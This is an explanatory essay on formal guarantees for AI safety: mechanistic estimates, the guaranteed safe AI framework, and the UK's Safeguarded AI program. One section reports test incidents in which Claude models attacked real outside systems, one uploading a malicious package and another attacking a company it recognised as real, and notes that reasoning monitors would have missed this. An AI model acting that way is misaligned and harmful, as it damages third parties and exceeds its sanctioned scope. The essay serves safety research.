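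Even a correct estimate can be too small to be useful. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of a huge number that nobody can yet factor. On any test distribution that people know how to sample from, the probability of misbehavior is practically zero, and training to reduce it would have no effect. Hilton counts this among the most serious objections. Researchers might fix this by defining the distribution indirectly, for instance as inputs that contain the correct factors, but the estimator would then have to work with inputs that nobody can produce.

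Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but he gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that the center will find out within 6 to 12 months.

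## What do advocates and critics of guaranteed safe AI each get right?

Generalization bounds and mechanistic estimates both describe a network's outputs, but whether an output does harm also depends on what happens afterward. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for proving things about those consequences. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the family and gave it a common framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system, because testers may miss a failure that an adversary later finds.

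### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The framework has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right.

Suppose an AI controls the heating in a laboratory. Once a minute it cuts the gap between the actual temperature and the target at least in half, and then the weather shifts the temperature by at most one degree in either direction. The specification is that the gap never exceeds two degrees. If the gap starts at two degrees or less, then a minute later it is at most 2/2 + 1 = 2 degrees. The same reasoning applies every minute, so the specification holds forever.

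The world model here is the assumed limit on how much the weather can shift the temperature, and the proof needs no probabilities for what the weather does within that limit. But if the weather can actually shift the temperature by 1.5 degrees, the gap can grow to nearly three degrees, and checking the proof won't reveal the problem. If the controller is a neural network, the verifier also has to prove from the network's weights that the controller always halves the gap. In 2026 verifiers could prove this kind of property for controllers with a few thousand weights.

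Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the way this example treats the weather. Since nobody can predict exactly what a person will do, the world model can list a set of possible behaviors, and the proof has to hold for all of them. A larger set is more likely to include what people really do but makes the specification harder to satisfy.

They grade each part of the framework by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

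| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalize | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
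| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider guarantees strong only if they come from verifiers at levels 8 to 10. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, so a guarantee can allow some chance of failure. On their scale for world models, a generalization bound is at level 0. They acknowledge that learning theory also produces formal guarantees, but object that these usually concern narrow measures of performance.

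### Proofs that hardware checks before it acts

A year earlier, in *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made a more sweeping case, calling provable safety the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do). Their main tool is proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a specification. Secure hardware would check the proof and refuse to run any program without a valid one. To stop a terrorist from making and spreading a virus, for example, they would require proofs of safety from the AI that designs molecules, the machine that synthesizes the DNA and the drones that could release the virus.

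This approach relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker for ordinary mathematics with only 300 lines of code. People could therefore use proofs from an AI they don't trust, even one far more intelligent than they are, as long as they trust the checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect most deployed programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks. Networks would discover the algorithms, and AI would rewrite them as code. One way to do this is to extract the algorithm from the trained weights, but the Alignment Research Center's struggle to explain a network with 432 weights suggests that this is very hard. The other way is for an AI to write down what it knows as code. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that this may require an AI already at human level, which some researchers think would be too late.

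Some advocates also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is right for an exact description of a finite machine, but the proof may be too long for anyone to find or store. Checking every input is also a proof, but large networks have far too many possible inputs to check. The theorem doesn't help with an arbitrary system. Defenders of the argument reply that they don't want to verify arbitrary systems, and that engineers should choose designs for which short proofs exist.

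### What the UK program has built

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed a program called Safeguarded AI with £59 million and made Dalrymple its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields with a "gatekeeper" verifying its outputs. By April 2025, nine teams had funding to develop quantitative guarantees for such fields, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

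In late 2025 ARIA canceled an £18 million project to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI had advanced faster than expected, so many of the necessary capabilities would probably arrive without the program's help. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. In the revised plan (*Safeguarded AI*, May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely.

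The program now aims to build open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces £22 million for eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In a call for further proposals, ARIA asks each team to state its assumptions about attackers and to let a separate team attack the verified component. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. The program is due to end in late 2027.

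The new direction has a good precedent. In a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, verified software components on real vehicles, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Ammann notes that the work of writing such proofs has scaled poorly with the size of the system, and that AI could change this.

Software is also where a world model is easiest to get right, because a program's instructions have an exact meaning, though ARIA did not give this as a reason for the change. The change means that ARIA's program will provide less evidence about guarantees for physical systems, the ones critics doubt most. The team on one of the earlier projects, on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of how the chains work. It is still working with companies to build and test AI systems for them.

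### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics object that proofs are about symbols, and that no one has a complete, usable set of rules for the physical and social world. For example, engineers verified software for landing the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proofs covered the program's internal logic, but they didn't guarantee a safe landing or even rule out a short circuit in the computer.

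Biology is much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Critics argue that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to people would require simulating a human body. In 2022, a leading whole-cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a cell engineered to be simple, and the human body has about 36 trillion cells.

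Even with perfect rules, predictions require data about the starting conditions. By 2024 neuroscientists had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes, so at that rate a whole brain would take more than a million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept the general point, noting that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not determine.

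Another objection is that a valid proof doesn't show that a particular machine matches the one it describes. A buyer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesizer still has to establish that the machine matches the description, with no hidden parts or manufacturing defects. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the system at all. Ammann lists this matching problem among the program's open problems.

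*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who fears that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This seems less serious, because current theories are extremely accurate under everyday conditions and a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. The main difficulty is that nobody can calculate from the laws of physics how a person or a city will behave.

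Advocates reply that many valuable properties don't need such calculations. A synthesizer could be built to make only sequences that have a regulator's digital signature. Proving that it does so requires a model of the machine and its cryptography, but not of the human body. The regulator still has to decide which sequences are safe, but the proof would prevent anyone from bypassing that decision.

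They also point out that a proof doesn't have to simulate the future. In the heating example, one inequality covers every future minute. For more complicated machines, researchers can train a network to find a suitable inequality and then check it separately, which is much easier than finding it. This works when a system has a simple quantity that stays within limits, but nobody knows of such a quantity for an economy or public opinion.

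Advocates also cite bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers used approximate models and design rules, and software could check whether an AI's designs follow the same rules. But engineers wrote those rules for people who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could search for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses. An AI that optimizes for cost could find such a design without any bad intent, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues say a specification for a capable system may have to be highly accurate.

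Advocates also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because a model that lets an attacker find one working plan may not be accurate enough for a verifier to rule out all such plans. They reply more modestly, and more convincingly, that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit so that regulators and others can challenge them.

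### World models compared with random sampling

A statistical bound avoids the modeling problem by sampling. A world model contains only what someone put into it, but if the test cases are random draws from the cases that matter, they reflect everything that influences those cases, including causes nobody has thought of.

In exchange, a world model can cover conditions that haven't occurred yet. The heating proof covers any weather within its limit, even weather chosen by an adversary, whereas a month of tests in mild weather guarantees nothing about a storm. The specification can also cover consequences, such as the temperature of a room, and not only the outputs that someone scored.

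Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for errors in the world model when calculating the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system with a proof of safety for n steps is actually safe for all of them with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε equal to one in a million, this is 99% for 10,000 steps but only 37% for a million steps.

Someone also has to establish the value of ε, for example by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million would then take about 3 million independent comparisons without an error, the same number as for any other failure that rare. The comparisons would also have to resemble the situations in which people will use the system. So if the evidence for a world model is statistical, the guarantee still depends on a sampling assumption.

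The alternative is to make the world model true by controlling the environment. A factory can keep people away from a robot, and a laboratory can disconnect a computer from the internet. Someone still has to check that these conditions hold, but doing so is simple enough.

### A simulation connected to the internet

An assumption of this kind failed in the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to be in a simulation cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

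Nobody had offered a formal guarantee for these tests, but someone could easily have proved that if a test network has no connection to the outside, nothing a model does over it can affect an outside computer. The proof takes one line and holds for every model, however dangerous. The test network did have an outside connection, so this valid proof would not have stopped Claude Mythos 5 from uploading a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover it until August.

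This supports the critics, because the false assumption was about a small, purpose-built environment, which should have been far easier to model than a hospital or a city. But it also supports the advocates, because engineers can verify isolation. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring a running system for signs that the world model is wrong. A program that watched for outside connections could have stopped the tests.

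Such a monitor should not rely on the AI's own account of its situation. Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated the incidents mainly as operational failures in which the models mistook real targets for part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward that belief. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. In reruns of the incident, the model kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

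Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic also found that monitors which read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. The open connection does not fully explain what happened, because verified isolation would have protected the outside companies without making the models less reckless.

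### Changing the system to suit the proof

The history of generalization bounds supports the advocates' advice to design systems for provability. Some theorists had suspected that the usual kind of proof could never give an informative bound for a large network. Researchers succeeded by adapting the network, the prior or the training to the proof, instead of trying to certify whatever ordinary training produced. Kaulen did the same for deductive proofs by training image classifiers to be easy to verify.

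These changes usually made the networks less accurate, although the drop was moderate for the language models that Zhu and colleagues certified. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that guarantees will take fewer resources over time, because developers could reuse specifications and verification tools for each new system. Tools for generalization bounds have been reusable, but each new network has needed its own certificate.

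Critics can answer that the researchers proved much less than safety. The bounds limit only an average error rate under a sampling assumption, often for a proxy model. A better prior or a shorter code made the penalty smaller but did not make the sampling assumption more likely to hold.

This success is therefore evidence about only the verifier, one of the three parts of guaranteed safe AI. People may find ways to prove much more about AI systems than now seems possible, especially if they can choose which systems to analyze. But redesigning a network won't correct an inaccurate model of the immune system or clarify a vague definition of harm. Better world models require discoveries about the world, and better specifications require people to agree on what they want.

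### Checking the answer instead of the network

Guaranteed safe AI can avoid verifying large networks by checking each output instead. One example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is translating a program from C into Rust. A language model writes the translation, and a verifier checks a proof that the two programs do the same thing and that the new one lacks certain security flaws. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's size, how it was trained, or whether it is trying to cheat.

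Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to chess, whose rules are much simpler than the strategy of a good player. The comparison also shows that how easy an output is to check depends on the property. Checking that a move is legal is easy, but checking that it doesn't lose the game may require searching a vast number of continuations.

A valid proof of this kind still leaves several things unproved, starting with whether the specification is what people wanted. In another of the paper's examples, an AI infers the intended function of old software and then writes a verified replacement. If the AI misunderstands the intention, the replacement will provably do the wrong thing. A proof checker can reject a false proof from a dishonest AI but not a misleading specification. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and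 the ARIA program is funding tools to help people audit them.

The hardware may also behave differently from the model in the proof. Proofs about software normally assume that a computer's memory keeps the values written to it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighboring cells flip. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of hardware, and propose extending the proofs to the physical level.

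A third gap is a program's effect on other systems. Proving that a program is secure against attack requires a model of that program and of what an attacker can send to it. Proving that it will never harm another system is much harder, because that requires a model of every system the program could reach. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database.

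Some outputs have no usable specification. For example, whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. A rule that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful would avoid the need to model those circumstances. But verifying that the AI follows this rule would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network, which nobody has.

Verifying a component has similar limits. A verified firewall could ensure that an AI agent communicates only through approved channels, whatever its weights are, but the proof would not cover what the agent sends through them. An agent allowed to write email could still persuade an employee to open another connection. Blocking a system may not be safe either, since a self-driving car can't shut off its controller at full speed. Dalrymple and colleagues would add a trustworthy backup that brings the car to a safe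 state, but the backup would need a world model of the road.
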